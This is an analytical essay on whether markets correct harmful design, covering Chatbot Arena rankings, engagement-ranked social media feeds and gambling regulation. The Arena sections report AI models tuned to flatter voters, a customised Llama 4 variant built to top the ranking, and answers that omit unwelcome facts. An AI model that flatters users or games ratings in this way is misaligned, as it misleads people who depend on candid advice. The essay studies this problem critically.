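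The preference also depends on who votes and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the same grading to Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared answers for a study of differing values. The overall gap in that dataset was only 1.5 points, and for wrong claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often.

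### What adjusting for style can and can't remove

Arena has tried to separate how models write from what they write. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the first adjustment, called style control. The ordinary calculation explains every win by the two models' ratings. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. Suppose an answer twice as long as its rival wins 60 percent of the time when the models are otherwise equal, an advantage of about 70 rating points. Style control would then remove about 70 points from the rating of a model that always writes twice as much as its rivals.

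Length mattered much more than the other features. With the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In 2025 Arena introduced sentiment control, which also accounts for emojis and tone. With this control, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

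These methods can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure. Suppose a shop owner gets two answers about a second shop, both with the same length, layout and friendly tone. One warns that the new shop would need twice the sales of the first just to pay the rent, while the other mentions that the rent needs watching. If the owner votes for the milder answer, the win is attributed to the model's quality because the two answers don't differ in measured style.

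Arena could also measure how often models agree with users, but penalising all agreement would reward models for contradicting users who are right. To penalise only unwarranted agreement, Arena would have to identify which users were wrong, and the voters themselves often can't tell.

Adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are longer because they are better, for instance because they explain their reasoning.

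### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of one model, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but many people assumed it was the one they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen.

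Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the public version to the ranking. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

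The gap between the two versions gives a rough test of how well style control works. The Decoder reported that style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If the versions differed mainly in manner, the adjustment removed only a small part of the advantage gained from customisation. They may also have differed in other ways that Meta hasn't described.

Outsiders exposed the mismatch quickly because they could compare the two versions. If Meta had released the experimental version to everyone, there would have been no mismatch to find. Meta evidently didn't think the version that won votes was the better product. In remarks that Willison quotes, it said that such rankings were easy to game, that tuning its own model to reach the top was "relatively easy", and that it preferred to be guided by what people report and do when they use its products. That preference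 is somewhat reassuring for those who trust the market, but flattery can also mislead a company that follows users' behaviour.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force in April, requires a company that wants a rating published before its model's full release to confirm in writing that the rated and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. The April policy also allowed a company to choose the system prompt for its public model, but the current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that provision.

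The identity rule makes the ranking less misleading, but a company that wants first place now has to give its customers the personality that won the votes. In 2025, Meta could use one version to win votes and give customers another.

### Testing many versions in private

Companies can also test several versions on Arena's voters before choosing one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Companies could keep the scores of rejected versions secret. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and the company could publish that score.

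The paper also argues that large companies get more of the voting data to learn from. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received a combined 29.7 percent. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

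Arena disputed much of this. It said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would inflate a score by only about 11 points, and that the effect would disappear as new votes came in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the experiment is not direct evidence about human votes.

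Fresh votes remove luck, as Arena says, but they don't remove a real difference in how much voters like each version. Suppose the 27 versions are equally useful and differ only in manner, which gives their true scores a standard deviation of 15 points. The top-scoring version will typically be about 30 points above the average, and it will keep that lead however many people vote. Arena says it is good that companies can use the site to find their best models, but for flattery, that depends on whether "best" means most useful or most pleasing.

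Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the versions they don't want.

### A business built on votes

In January 2026 investors put $150 million into Arena, valuing it at $1.7 billion. By June, eight months after it began selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). It then had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes.

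AI companies therefore pay Arena for information about what its voters like. This makes the voters' taste easier to learn and train on, though it doesn't mean the companies can buy a higher rating. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models built from millions of its users' preferences. The votes can also become a reward signal for training. In October, Arena described using five million votes, together with written criteria, to train an image generator that reached second place in its own ranking of such systems.

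Companies also advertise their rankings. When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it promoted the model's first place on Arena's text ranking. Its predecessor, Grok 4, had been 33rd, according to Heise's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*, and xAI had focused the new model's training on style, personality and helpfulness. In xAI's own tests, the two versions of Grok 4.1 had sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23 (lower is better), according to Gizmodo, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* described a rise from earlier models. xAI changed many things at once, so the sycophancy may not have contributed to the higher rank, but it evidently didn't keep Grok from reaching first place.

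### Have checked answers replaced votes?

Rankings that check answers have developed alongside Arena but have not replaced it. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, for example, scores models on factual accuracy. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* reported that the model ranked third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and first in Arena's web development ranking.

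In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the claims in each answer. Accuracy counts for a quarter of the combined score, which visitors see only if they switch it on. After labelling more than two million claims, Arena found votes and accuracy "largely orthogonal", with only a weak positive correlation. The weak correlation may partly reflect how similar the models are in accuracy, since about 87 percent of the claims in the text ranking were true. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as accuracy counts for more.

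The accuracy check covers only objective claims that an automated system can verify on the web. It would catch a wrong tax deadline, but it wouldn't assess the opinion that a second shop is bold and well timed or detect that the answer left out the rent. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, measures whether agents act without permission, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work they haven't done, but it doesn't measure flattery.

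Expert judges could notice the missing rent, but style can influence them too. Findeis and colleagues analysed a dataset in which experts and non-experts compared the same answers. Both groups favoured longer answers. The link between length and preference was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. Language models are cheaper judges, but Arena found that they choose their own answers 70 percent more often than people choose those answers.

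## Did markets and public backlash correct engagement-driven social media?

ChatGPT has existed only since late 2022, so markets have had little time to correct AI assistants. Social media companies have spent much longer using people's behavior to decide what to show them. They have also faced nearly every pressure that might correct a product, including bored users, an advertising boycott, leaked documents and jury trials.

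### How ranking by engagement works

A feed has room for only a few of the available posts, so the platform ranks them. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or linger over it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the highest-scoring posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and pauses of at least two minutes.

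The weights can matter more than the predictions. In 2018 Facebook adopted a points system that gave a like one point and a significant comment 30, according to a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog and a 1 percent chance of leaving a significant comment on it. The photo scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the same user has a 2 percent chance of liking a political insult and a 4 percent chance of leaving a significant comment on it, the insult scores 0.02 + 1.2 = 1.22, about three times as much, even if the comment would be an objection.

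Engagement data show little sign of users' regret. If a user argues with strangers under an insulting post for half an hour and goes to bed annoyed, the platform records several comments and 30 minutes of attention, and the model learns to predict more of both from similar posts. The user might come back less often, but a missed visit doesn't show which post caused it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. Platforms collect stated preferences mainly through surveys and controls such as a "do not recommend" button, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom have such data.

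### Facebook's attempt at a healthier feed

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over articles and videos from publishers. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Fortune (2018) reported at the end of that month that changes to the feed had reduced time on Facebook by roughly 5 percent.

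The company also had a second motive, according to the internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. Up to this point, market correction was working much as its defenders expect, since the company saw its users losing interest and redesigned its main product.

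The redesign also succeeded by the company's own figures. It slowed the fall in comments and, in tests in August 2018, it mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. The company kept the redesign despite these responses.

Publishers and politicians noticed the effects sooner than the public did. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that fall to complain that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals were not. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so he was not a neutral observer, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half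 to 80 percent. The researchers blamed much of this on the weight given to reshares, which were unusually likely to contain falsehoods, abuse and violence.

Facebook engineers began proposing fixes in April 2019. One was to stop favouring posts that the model predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook made this change for health and civic information in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions the company was measuring.

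From 2017, Facebook weighted emoji reactions at five times a like, including the "angry" face that people used to show dislike. Staff proposed reducing the weights in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment and did not cut them to one and a half times a like until 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. When Facebook finally set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not change, as Nieman Lab (2021) reported. The Cato Institute objected to the outcry, pointing out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the old weights promoted far more posts that people loved. That is a fair point about the total effect, but removing the weight on "angry" still improved what users saw. Facebook had kept a harmful setting for years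 although removing it did not measurably reduce activity, so companies can evidently leave a fault in place even when they don't profit from it.

The public learned most of this in the fall of 2021, more than three and a half years after the announcement. Frances Haugen, a product manager, had searched Facebook's internal network for research and reports before she left in May (Hao, 2021, *Frances Haugen says Facebook’s algorithms are dangerous. Here’s why*). She gave the documents to the Wall Street Journal and then identified herself on television. She explained to Congress that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook" (*Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*, 2021). When tobacco companies claimed that filters made cigarettes safer, she said, scientists could buy the cigarettes and test them, but nobody outside Facebook could test its claims that way.

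### Whether people wanted what they used

The documents came from critics inside the company, so independent experiments are a useful check. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

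| Judgement | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The writer is angry | +0.47 |
| The writer is angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| The writer is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| The reader feels better about political opponents | −0.17 |
| The reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

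In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants liked its tweets only slightly better overall than those in a simple list of new tweets, and they liked its political tweets less. This is a mixed result for critics of ranking, because the algorithm did no worse than the list on most subjects.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, using only what each participant said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking posts by considered opinions instead of clicks would therefore make feeds less angry but might also show people less disagreement, since people ask for agreement even when they have time to think. However, the researchers had only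 about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

Other researchers have estimated how much people use social media against their own wishes. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults. One intervention paid people to reduce their use temporarily, and its effects lasted after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. The other let people limit their own future screen time. Participants given this option cut their use substantially, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with how much they scrolled.

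In a June 2026 brief on the study, Allcott and colleagues attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction, meaning habit combined with a lack of self-control. The estimate depends on an economic model as well as the experiment, and people presumably want the other two-thirds of their use. The study also found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form, so those who most need a time limit may not look for one.

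People who know they would be better off without a platform may still stay because everyone else is there. Suppose a student would need $40 to give up TikTok for a month while her friends stayed, but would pay $20 to have everyone, including her, give it up. A standard economic measure records a benefit of $40, although she would prefer TikTok not to exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern in experiments with college students that had real incentives. TikTok and Instagram both benefited users by the standard measure. After accounting for the harm of being left out, the experiments found that both made users worse off, and large shares of active users preferred a world without them. College students may worry more than other people about missing what their friends see, but for a product like this, high retention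 is weak evidence that users are glad it exists.

### Users, advertisers and investors

Fear that users would leave changed Facebook's design by helping to produce the 2018 ranking. But it pushed the company to revive interaction, and provoking anger is an easy way to do that. Facebook still had nearly three billion users in 2021, so the users who said in surveys that their feeds had got worse mostly didn't leave.

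Advertisers provide Facebook's revenue, and in July 2020 more than 1,000 companies tried to use that power by pausing their spending over hate speech. The boycott affected Facebook's rules for removing posts, and the company promised an outside audit of how it policed hate speech, but it kept ranking posts by predicted engagement. Its revenue rose from about $71 billion in 2019 to $86 billion in 2020. Facebook had millions of other advertisers, mostly small firms that relied on it to find customers, and the boycott by famous brands barely affected them.

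Investors reacted to Haugen too. Facebook's shares fell about 5 percent on the Monday after her television interview, but its services were also offline for around six hours that day, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to her. In February 2022, the shares fell 26 percent in a day after the company, by then called Meta, reported the first quarterly drop in Facebook's daily users and warned of lost advertising income. Zuckerberg responded by putting more effort into Reels, short videos that an algorithm selects, so pressure from investors that time moved the design toward more engagement.

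Studies of share prices find that investors punish companies far more for harming customers than for harming strangers. People who use social media for free fall somewhere between the two. The paying customers are advertisers, and they lose nothing when a user regrets an evening on Instagram.

### What the companies changed by themselves

Facebook did sometimes act on what users told it. In August 2021 it said its ranking would put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Surveys had shown that users wanted less politics, and the company was facing criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January. Lars Backstrom, a senior engineer, conceded that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook still ranked the rest of the feed by engagement.

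Meta introduced Teen Accounts in 2024, a year after a coalition of states sued the company. The accounts are private by default, limit contact from strangers and filter out some content. These are sensible precautions against predators and unsuitable material, but they did not replace the personalised feed, which adapts to what keeps a teenager scrolling.

In the Facebook documents, the company generally fixed its ranking when doing so reduced engagement only slightly or when the subject had become politically dangerous. This approach leaves in place the faults that raise engagement most, though an executive could understandably regard it as responsible management.

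### Trials over harm to minors

Courts have got further than users or advertisers did, although most of the results date from 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. According to Scientific American (2026), the companies were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and in failing to warn users about the risks. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed.

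New Mexico won a larger case. In March, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about their sexual exploitation. In August, a judge added $567 million, mostly for treatment. ABC News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567M to address kids' mental health online* (2026) reports that the state had also asked for fundamental changes to limit addictive features. The judge instead ordered information screens, better detection of children's ages and regular progress reports. He thought it unfair to make Meta verify ages when its competitors did not have to.

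The biggest change came from a settlement with Meta on 26 August 2026, soon after a trial brought by four states began in Oakland. Nearly every state joined the settlement, but New Mexico did not, nor did Florida, whose attorney general thought it too weak. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, or $18 billion including a separate agreement with Texas. The list below combines terms from Meta (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

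| Feature of Facebook and Instagram | What changes for users under 18 in the states that joined |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A limit of two hours across both apps, which only a parent can lift |
| Use at night | No feed from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | Stays on unless the teenager or a parent turns it off |
| Personalised feed | Stays the default, but a teenager can choose an unpersonalised one and a parent can require it |
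| Infinite scroll | Stays, with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |

The first three rows are real limits on engagement, and market pressure had produced nothing like them. The last three concern the features that create the engagement, and for those the settlement mostly offers a choice. A teenager who struggles to stop scrolling still needs the self-control to find the setting. Adults keep the same product as before. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who make similar complaints about infinite scroll and default algorithms. It also reports that an independent auditor will get access to Meta's internal data, but that the states will apparently have to keep the audits confidential, so parents may never see the figures.

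It is too early to say whether even the firm limits work. Meta has six months from the settlement date to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026), which gives it until late February 2027. The money alone probably won't transform the company. Spread over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, about 2 percent of Facebook's 2020 revenue, and Meta has grown a great deal since.

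Other cases have ended without verdicts. According to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*, a second Los Angeles trial was due to test two teenagers' claims, but TikTok and YouTube settled, then Meta, and finally Snap, the maker of Snapchat, during jury selection on 2 November. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies. Thousands of lawsuits remain. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, and Meta says it will appeal.

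### How much harm does the evidence show?

The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have taken steps to make the platforms safe. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded to the 2021 revelations by pointing out that some political divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The timing and some research support him. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the Facebook and Instagram algorithms by Andrew Guess and others, which found no significant effect on users' hostility to their political opponents over periods of up to three months.

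That doesn't conflict with what Milli's team found. People can feel worse about their opponents right after reading an angry tweet and be back to normal by the time a researcher asks again. An experiment on individual users would also miss any effect on what politicians and publishers write, which is the effect the Polish party described. If a ranking makes every party nastier, users with and without it see nastier posts, so comparing the two groups won't reveal that change.

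Evidence on young people's mental health is also unsettled. Scientific American mentions research comparing the pull of social media to that of gambling, but also evidence that young people who use it in moderation report greater well-being than those who don't use it at all. That may be because happier teenagers use it more moderately. A jury has to decide whether a design harmed one plaintiff, so a $6 million verdict doesn't show whether social media harms teenagers in general, and neither does a settlement without an admission.

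I think the evidence that people regret their social media use is stronger than the evidence that it does them lasting psychological damage. People who are offered a tool to limit their use take it, and many say they would rather the platform didn't exist. Both findings show that engaged users can be dissatisfied, even if they aren't depressed or radicalised.

### How far assistants resemble social media

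An AI company that selects new versions by retention has the same blind spot as a feed that ranks posts by comments. Better measurement alone may not solve the problem, since Facebook had a better measure in its summer 2018 surveys but still ranked posts by engagement. OpenAI reconsidered GPT-4o much faster, within days.

One reason for the difference is that assistants have few network effects. A student who deletes Instagram loses touch with what her friends are doing, but a shop owner who cancels ChatGPT loses only some stored conversations. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe should therefore be rare among users of assistants, and a company that annoys its users risks losing more of them. But easy switching also makes it riskier to be the first company to offer a more candid assistant. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and about $5 billion of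 its settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and payments. If Meta is right about teenagers, users of assistants could move even faster, because switching wouldn't cut them off from friends.

Harm from social media is also easier for other people to see than harm from an AI's advice. BuzzFeed could count which of its posts spread, political parties could see what worked for their rivals, and a parent can notice that a child has been scrolling for hours. A conversation with an AI about opening a second shop may last ten minutes, and nobody else reads it. Even the new limits for teenagers wouldn't prevent this kind of harm, because they restrict hours and notifications, and an AI can give bad advice in a short conversation without sending any notifications.

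Many social media users know they scroll too much, so they accept tools that help them stop, but the shop owner doesn't know there is anything to stop. Leaked documents can reveal problems that users haven't noticed, but Haugen could copy Facebook's research only because Facebook had done it. Employees of an AI company can't leak similar research if the company has never checked whether its assistant leaves the rent out of business advice.

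## What corrected harmful design in gambling?

An online gambling company records every bet, so it can tell which customers are losing too much without special research. Gambling is still a hard test for market correction, because most customers return willingly and seem content. In the Gambling Commission's latest survey of Great Britain, 78 percent of gamblers felt positive or neutral about their gambling. Only 2.4 percent of adults reached the usual threshold for problem gambling, a score of eight on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has nine questions about matters such as borrowing money to gamble. People who reach that threshold bring in far more than their share of revenue, so a company that protected them would lose some of its most profitable customers.

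### How much revenue comes from people who are harmed?

The most reliable figures on heavy spending come from account records. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed transactions from 139,152 British accounts with seven operators over the year to June 2019. It ranked customers by the amount they staked. If it had ranked them by losses, the heaviest losers would have accounted for more than 100 percent of revenue, because revenue is what customers lose minus what other customers win.

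The top 1 percent of accounts supplied 37.4 percent of revenue, the top 5 percent supplied 66.9 percent, and the bottom half supplied 0.51 percent. The study's figures imply that accounts in the top 1 percent lost an average of about £10,000 a year, when the median British household had £29,400 to spend.

Some of those customers can afford it. Account records don't show who is being harmed, but surveys can. A Finnish survey described in *Gambling consumption and harm* found that problem gamblers were 2.8 percent of the sample and accounted for 18.8 percent of spending. The top 4.2 percent of gamblers by spending accounted for half of all spending, but only 29 percent of them were problem gamblers.

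American sports betting appears to depend heavily on problem gamblers. A report for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024) estimated that problem gamblers, 1.8 percent of the state's adults, supplied 51 percent of sports betting revenue and 21.5 percent of all legal gambling revenue. At-risk gamblers, another 4.9 percent of adults, supplied 49.1 percent of all legal gambling revenue. In Massachusetts, the two groups together supplied 90 percent of gambling revenue, according to Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024).

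Survey estimates like Connecticut's depend on people remembering what they spent, which they do badly. Forrest and McHale cite a study in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site reported how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days. Only 4.1 percent came within 10 percent of the true figure.

Britain's best-known figure on gambling profits, that 60 percent come from the 5 percent of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk, is probably wrong. A speaker in Parliament repeated it in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Waugh, in *Supplementary Written Evidence from Dan Waugh, Partner at Regulus Partners (GAM0012)*, traces it to a 2018 think-tank report that used data on stakes, not profits, from a sample that deliberately included extra problem gamblers. The report then compared these gamblers' share of online stakes with their share of the whole population,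 including people who never gamble. Waugh estimates that the method supports a figure closer to 55 percent of online stakes from 26 percent of online gamblers.

Waugh is a former strategy director of a casino and bingo company, but his correction is convincing. He also points out that a customer could enter the top 5 percent of online betting accounts by losing £83 a month, which many people would consider ordinary spending on a hobby. This is a fair objection to treating everyone in that group as a victim, though it has little bearing on the top 1 percent.

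Even on the lower estimates, an operator has a strong reason not to act alone. Suppose problem gamblers supply 20 percent of its revenue and its profit is 15 percent of revenue. If it stopped taking their money and its costs stayed the same, it would lose money. To make up the difference, customers in the bottom half of Forrest and McHale's ranking would have to spend about 40 times as much as they do.

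### Which designs keep people playing?

A slot machine player who stakes £1 across several lines and gets 30 pence back has lost 70 pence, but the machine still flashes and plays a victory tune. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviews this feature along with near misses. Disguised losses make it harder for players to track how much they have won or lost overall, which few gamblers seem to know anyway.

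The evidence that near misses keep people playing slot machines is much weaker than its reputation, according to *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019). A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon when three cherries would have won. The psychologist B.F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing, and the idea has become widely accepted. In one frequently cited experiment, people played for longer if they kept seeing near misses after the wins had stopped. But earlier in that experiment, every win had followed a near miss, and 75 percent of near misses were followed by a win on the next spin. On a real slot machine, near misses don't predict wins. In Pisklak and colleagues' own tests, near misses did not prolong play in pigeons or people.

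Near misses affect brain activity and what players report feeling, so they may matter in ways these tests missed. Still, a regulator would have trouble using such mixed evidence to justify a ban. The effect of stakes and speed is much easier to establish because it follows from arithmetic.

Britain's fixed-odds betting terminals, electronic gaming machines in betting shops, let a customer stake £100 every 20 seconds, or £18,000 an hour. In single-zero roulette, the house keeps 1/37 of all stakes on average, so a customer betting at that rate would lose about £486 an hour. With a maximum stake of £2, the average loss would be less than £10 an hour.

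### From £100 to £2

Britain had 34,000 of these terminals in 2016, and people spent £1.82 billion a year on them, according to the University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling*. The public health body RSPH had called for a £2 limit in March 2015. The following month the government took the milder step of attaching conditions to higher stakes, hoping to help players stay in control, according to DCMS's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015*.

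The government announced the £2 limit in 2018. Pinsent Masons' *Curbs to be placed on stakes at fixed odds betting terminals* quotes the minister, Tracey Crouch, who called the machines an outlier because of how quickly people could lose large sums. The limit took effect on 1 April 2019. The Bennett School's *More troubles for the High Street* (2019) says it followed years of research, a long campaign and a ministerial resignation. An academic who had argued for the cut wrote in The Conversation's *Fixed-odds betting terminal cap must be just the start of gambling regulation* that the industry had lobbied against it throughout.

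Spending on the machines fell at once. Annual losses dropped from over £1.1 billion to £624 million in the year to September 2019, and The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically* notes that half of that year came before the cut. If people kept losing money at the old rate until April, they lost about £550 million in the first six months and £74 million in the next six, a fall of almost 90 percent.

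Those figures cover a single legal category of machine, so they leave out money that players moved to other games. In early 2026, machines in the largest betting shop chains took £276 million in three months, or about £1.1 billion a year, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). This suggests that a good deal of machine gambling survived at lower stakes, but it doesn't show that the cut failed, because the total covers more kinds of game and isn't adjusted for inflation.

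The cut also had drawbacks. *Six months on*, Barber's report in the Racing Post, described heavy shop closures. Some customers presumably went online, where slots had no legal stake limit for another six years. Vaughan Lewis, an industry consultant, told a parliamentary committee that demand had already been moving from shops to websites and from sports betting to casino-style games, which makes it hard to say how much the limit contributed.

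The cut's effect on harm is less certain than its effect on spending. Waugh told the same committee that problem gambling in the main health survey for England was lower in 2024 than in 2015, but still within its usual range. The terminals were one product among many, so even a large benefit to their heaviest users might barely change the national figure.

### Online slots and the levy

The government limited online slots stakes to £5 a spin in April 2025, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 in May. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024), the government intended the limits to make losses less intense for people at risk of harm. In its figures for January to March 2026, the Gambling Commission compares the market with the last quarter before the limits.

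| Online slots, largest operators | January to March 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' total losses | £773 million | Up 12% |
| Monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | Up 6% |
| Sessions | 202 million | Up 18% |
| Spins per session | 124 | Down from 136 |
| Loss per session | £3.82 | Down from £4.01 |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 8.9 million | Down 12% |

People lost slightly less in each session but played more sessions, so total losses rose. Some operators had also changed how they measure a session, which could explain part of the drop in session length and in losses per session.

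The limits probably didn't affect most spins. Customers lost about 3 pence per spin, which implies an average stake of around 75 pence if slots keep about 4 percent of stakes, as online gaming did in Forrest and McHale's data. A £5 limit can protect someone who used to stake £50 without changing that average much, just as harm to a small group of an assistant's users can go unnoticed in a company's overall ratings. What happened to the heaviest losers therefore matters most. The Gambling Commission expects early findings from an independent evaluation by the end of 2026.

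The figures do count against the warning in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *A safer bet* (2021) that a £2 limit online would make the games unplayable for many gamblers. The number of spins rose by 7 percent, though most adults got a higher limit than £2.

A compulsory levy on gambling companies now pays for research, prevention and treatment. Grainne Hurst of the Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body, said the industry had previously given £170 million for such work voluntarily (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026). The levy gives public bodies more control over the money but doesn't change any game. In February 2025, a minister told Parliament that a government health office would lead prevention work in England (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

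### What operators did with their own data

Online operators offer deposit limits, which cap how much a customer can pay in, and self-exclusion, which lets customers ban themselves. Forrest and McHale mention one study that found online gambling safer than offline, possibly because of tools like these, but they consider the question unsettled.

Such tools help only people who recognise their problem and manage to use them. In Connecticut, almost 4,000 people joined the state's self-exclusion list between 2021 and early 2024. But Connecticut Public's *As March Madness tips off, gambling in CT could shift* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found problem gamblers had to follow complicated procedures to leave online platforms. Outsiders can't easily check how well the tools work. The betting company DraftKings told Connecticut Public (2022) that it collects data on the tools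 but doesn't share records of individual players.

Operators can also use algorithms to flag risky play without waiting for customers to ask for help. British operators contacted customers 5.2 million times about their gambling in the first quarter of 2026, 32 percent more than a year earlier. Most of these contacts were automated, and direct contacts fell by 9 percent. The count doesn't show whether anyone gambled less afterwards.

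Flagging only the biggest spenders would miss many problem gamblers. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, a study of 945 online casino players, found that the 248 problem gamblers deposited less money than the others. American research suggests a similar pattern. Wilbur, one of the researchers, told Clark of the University of California, San Diego, that much of the revenue may come from wealthy "whales" while most of the problems fall on poorer "minnows". High spending is still a useful warning sign. British high spenders are two to five times as likely as other customers to show signs of debt problems, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026).

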